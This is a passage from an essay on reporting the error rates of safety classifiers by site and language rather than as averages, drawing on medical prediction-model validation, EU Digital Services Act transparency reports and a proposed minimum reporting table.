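Hu compares classifiers by cost. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs λ, then at prevalence *p*

cost per item = (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate + *p* × λ × miss rate.

Suppose a company is choosing between two of the general-purpose models in Safety-Flag and considers both errors equally costly. Averaged over the seven test sets, OLMo-2-7B flags 9.8% of harmless items and misses 54.1% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flags 18.6% and misses 8.7%. (Hu treats the Qwen figures as indicative only, because they come from a single run at mixed numerical precision.) Choosing OLMo over Qwen saves 8.8 false alarms per 100 harmless items and adds 45.4 misses per 100 harmful ones, so the two models cost the same when

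8.8 × (1 − *p*) = 45.4 × *p*, which gives *p* = 8.8/54.2, or 16.2%.

OLMo has the lower expected loss below that prevalence and Qwen has the lower loss above it. But the company could also flag nothing, which has an expected loss of *p* per item, lower than either model's at any prevalence below 16.9%. OLMo is therefore never the best of the three options. Changing the loss assigned to a miss doesn't help OLMo, because a higher λ has the same effect on the comparison as higher odds of harm. A buyer who saw only the averages would reject OLMo.

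The results on individual test sets lead to different choices. The table gives errors per 100 items at a prevalence of 20%, which might be realistic for a queue of user reports.

| Error rates taken from | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Flag nothing | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven sets | 18.7 | 16.6 | 20 | Qwen |
| Ethics | 18.2 | 9.0 | 20 | Qwen |
| XSTest | 10.4 | 22.4 | 20 | OLMo |
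| BeaverTails | 24.4 | 27.6 | 20 | flag nothing |

A company whose messages resemble XSTest's would make more than twice as many errors with the model that has the better averages. Sampling error is too small to explain the results on Ethics and XSTest, but on BeaverTails the gap between OLMo and flagging nothing is close to the margin of error. The ranking in each row would also hold in traffic with 1% prevalence if a miss were counted as about 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

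Averages over people can hide similar differences. Riley and colleagues (2016) compared two models of heart-disease risk in 1.1 million women. The overall ratio of expected to observed cases was 1.01 for QRISK2 and 1.03 for the Framingham score, so both looked accurate. But Framingham overestimated the risk for women aged 40 to 64 and underestimated it for those aged 70 to 74, and the errors nearly cancelled out. QRISK2 was accurate at every age. Doctors who relied on Framingham would have treated too many younger women and too few older ones.

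### Medical guidance and medical practice

A site can also make its predictions worse by using the average to correct them. In their 2023 article, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.65, but the prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.23 to 1.89. Given that average, a hospital might reasonably multiply every prediction by 0.65. If its true ratio were 1.89, the original model would predict about half of the deaths, and the corrected one only about a third.

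Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it and monitoring it afterwards. They also see no scientific basis for judging a model by whether its AUROC exceeds a fixed value such as 0.7 or 0.8. In their view, good results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring but wouldn't guarantee good performance at the next one.

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of advice into a checklist called TRIPOD-Cluster, for studies with data from several hospitals, countries or earlier studies (clusters). The researchers surveyed 77 statisticians, epidemiologists, doctors and journal editors twice while drafting it. Under the checklist, researchers should report performance, with uncertainty intervals, "overall and for each cluster". Separate items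 cover the results of any analysis of heterogeneity and how definitions and measurements differ from those in the development data. TRIPOD-Cluster therefore treats variation as an addition to the average. If space is short, researchers can summarise the main results in a table and put the rest in a supplement.

Medical researchers often ignore such advice. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found an assessment of calibration in only 36.2% of them. Just two studies were devoted entirely to testing an existing model. Among the 451 studies that reported an AUROC, the average was 0.86, with an *I*² of 98.6% and a prediction interval from 0.68 to 0.94. For epilepsy and functional surgery, the average was 0.84, but the interval ran from 0.14 to 0.99, almost the whole possible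 range. These intervals describe the spread across many models and tasks, so they don't show how much any one model would vary between hospitals.

The review also found very few AUROCs below 0.70. Ghimire and colleagues consider this consistent with selective publication, although differences in task difficulty could produce a similar pattern. A developer who reports only the sites where a classifier did well would bias the average in the same way, and readers could detect this only if the developer listed every site tested.

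### The case for averages

An average is the right figure for some decisions. If one team reviews flags from every product, its workload depends on the total number of flags. Averages also show which of two classifier versions makes fewer errors overall when a developer tests both on the same traffic. The arguments against publishing results for each site are more debatable.

Small sites produce noisy estimates, so some will look bad by chance. Riley and colleagues account for this with a funnel plot, which shows each site's result against its precision, with wider limits for less precise results. They examined QRISK2 in 364 general practices, and about 18 would fall outside the 95% limits even if QRISK2 ranked patients equally well in all of them. They treat practices outside the limits as worth investigating, and they advise researchers to specify possible causes of variation in advance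 rather than search the data for an explanation that fits. A developer could use the same plot for customers or languages and publish partially pooled estimates beside the raw ones. Publishing only the average would avoid false discoveries but hide real differences.

Buyers and regulators want one number that they can compare across products. An average is comparable only if every developer uses the same mix of sites. The small version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 68.5% of harmless Hindi ones. Its average would be 26.7% on a test with 10% Hindi prompts and 45.3% on a test with 50%. When epidemiologists compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations, they apply the same age weights to every country. A regulator could likewise set a fixed list of languages and weights for the headline figure. Buyers with unusual traffic would still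 need the results for each language to apply their own weights.

Labeling messages from each site costs money, but often less than it seems. Suppose a developer can afford to label 10,000 harmless messages from ten products, and the false-alarm rate is 1% in each. A random sample of all traffic would give the overall rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. If the developer instead labeled 1,000 messages from each product, it would know each product's rate to within about 0.6 points. The overall rate would be just as precise as before if the products had equal traffic, but if one product had 91% of the traffic and the others had 1% each, the margin of error for the overall rate would grow to nearly 0.6 points. This loss is usually worth accepting, because a random sample would contain only about 100 messages from each small product. Measuring misses this way would cost far more.

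The best reason to withhold some results is that published weak spots could help attackers. Hu acknowledges that an adversary could use Safety-Flag to find a moderator that under-flags a particular kind of harm, but adds that the models and test sets are already public. Withholding results does little to protect a guard with open weights, because attackers can run their own tests. It does more to protect a dangerous-capability classifier that outsiders can reach only through a company's service, where repeated attempts may get an account closed. A list of the languages in which such a classifier misses most would save attackers a lot of work.

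False-alarm rates are less risky to publish than miss rates, although a rate near zero in one language may mean that the classifier hardly flags anything in it. A developer could publish false-alarm rates for each site and give miss rates only as a range across unnamed sites. Users affected by false alarms would then get the figures that matter most to them.

Attackers also adapt, so results from past sites may not predict future ones. This is a good reason to distrust a narrow prediction interval for misses, which is calculated on the assumption that new sites resemble old ones. Averages have the same weakness, because they come from the same past attacks. Results for separate periods at least show how fast performance changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe models of kidney injury developed on American veterans admitted to hospital in 2003. The models' AUROCs stayed near 0.75 until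 2012, but the models overestimated the risk more each year. A single average over the whole period would have hidden this trend. Adaptation is less of a problem for false alarms, since most harmless users have no reason to study how the classifier works.

### The Digital Services Act

European law already requires some platforms to report error rates by language. Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires reports on content moderation to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Under Article 42(2)(c), very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the templates for these reports, and the first reports to use them cover the second half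 of 2025.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the transparency reports of eight social media platforms. The reporting templates have fields for accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and in each of the EU's 24 official languages. The first four columns of figures below come from the study, and the last is an estimate derived from them.

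| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages | about 7% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages | about 75% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | none | about 74% |
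| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | by country | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | by country | impossible |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | by country | about 1% |

(The study contradicts itself on LinkedIn, which it also describes as reporting by country.)

The last column shows why nobody should rank the platforms by these figures. For each violating item, there are on average 1 − recall misses and recall × (1 − precision)/precision false alarms. The two kinds of error together make up everything that accuracy leaves out, so

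share of violating items = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision].

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube apparently measured their systems on content that was nearly all harmless, as ordinary posts are. TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to have used samples made up mostly of violations, such as posts they had already removed. Recall measured on known violations leaves out those that nobody found, which is another case of verification bias. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items, because the formula gives a share above 100%. The estimates are rough if a platform averaged its figures over languages or countries, but rounding alone can't explain differences this large.

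Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, a trade-press summary of TikTok's report, supports this reading. According to the summary, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of those decisions were accurate. These figures match TikTok's recall and precision. Its "recall" is therefore probably the share of known violations that it handled automatically, which a platform could raise by employing fewer moderators. Facebook's much lower recall of 52% may be closer to what the word normally means.

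YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% is equally uninformative, because a system that flagged nothing would match it if about 1.1% of the items were violations. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that the company may have defined recall differently from the other platforms. It reported advertisements separately, with a recall of 99.96%.

Even one platform's figures are hard to compare over time. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the templates took effect, and its next report gave 91.8%. The new templates may explain some or all of the drop.

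The breakdown by language can miss languages in which a classifier works badly. Snapchat says it generally doesn't track the language of content and uses the country instead. But Belgium has three official languages, and German is an official language in several countries, so results by country can't show whether a classifier works badly in German. A list of official EU languages also leaves out Arabic, in which hate-speech detectors did poorly on real tweets.

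The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the common reporting format makes it easy to compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that such counts don't measure errors. In late 2024, Meta's quarterly actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta wrongly removed more posts, but it doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, because people differ in how readily they appeal. For the same reason, the Commission's figure that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions doesn't show what share of all decisions were wrong.

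Davy calls the accuracy indicators published so far "essentially meaningless" and notes that the regulation on templates did not address how to define the metrics. The platforms' figures support this criticism. Facebook and Instagram report on all 24 languages, which shows that a large company can do so, but a breakdown is of little use if each company draws its sample differently. A rule for safety classifiers would have to specify which items to sample and whose labels to use before requiring results by site.

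### What only auditors might see

Some details needed to check a report are too sensitive to publish. Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency is meaningful only if outsiders can verify it, and notes that critics have long seen platforms' reports as public relations. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act therefore requires independent audits. Davy adds that Article 40 lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms.

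A developer of dangerous-capability classifiers could use a similar arrangement. Auditors would see the test questions, the labels and the miss rate for each kind of attack. They would then state publicly whether the developer's summary was correct and whether it left out any sites where the classifier did badly. They could also check that the classifier was running at every site, which would have uncovered the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Auditors would need agreed measures as well as access, because Davy finds that the first audit reports on the largest platforms barely discuss how to measure whether moderation works.

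### A minimum report

The table sets out a report that would let a site judge whether published results apply to it. It adapts TRIPOD-Cluster to safety classifiers.

| Part | What to publish | What to show only to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | version, test dates, what counts as a flag | exact thresholds, if attackers could use them |
| Sites | every site tested, how the developer chose them, each site's share of traffic, known sites left out | names of customers |
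| Items and labels | numbers of harmful and harmless items per site, how the developer sampled them, who labelled them and under which policy | private conversations and secret test questions |
| False alarms | rate and 95% interval for each site | usually nothing |
| Misses | rate and 95% interval for each site, or a range over unnamed sites for dangerous capabilities | rate for each site and kind of attack |
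| Calibration | intercept and slope for each site, if anyone reads the scores as probabilities | scores and labels for individual items |
| Summary | average, the weights behind it, and a prediction interval for a new site | data needed to repeat the calculation |

Descriptions of the sites help readers interpret a poor result. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models of cardiovascular disease in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so about a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank. Without a description of the patients, a reader might have blamed the models for the whole drop.

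The summary can be short. For Qwen2.5-32B's false alarms in Safety-Flag, it might read: "6% to 30% on seven test sets with about 100 harmless items each; typical rate 18%; prediction interval for a similar test set 5% to 47%." This is one line longer than the average of 18.6% alone, but it shows how widely the rate varies. Hu has also released every model's verdict and score on each item, so a company can recalculate the rates for the kinds of item it expects to receive.

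Sites with too little data should stay in the report, with their counts and intervals. A customer with similar traffic would then know that the classifier's miss rate at those sites is still almost entirely unknown.
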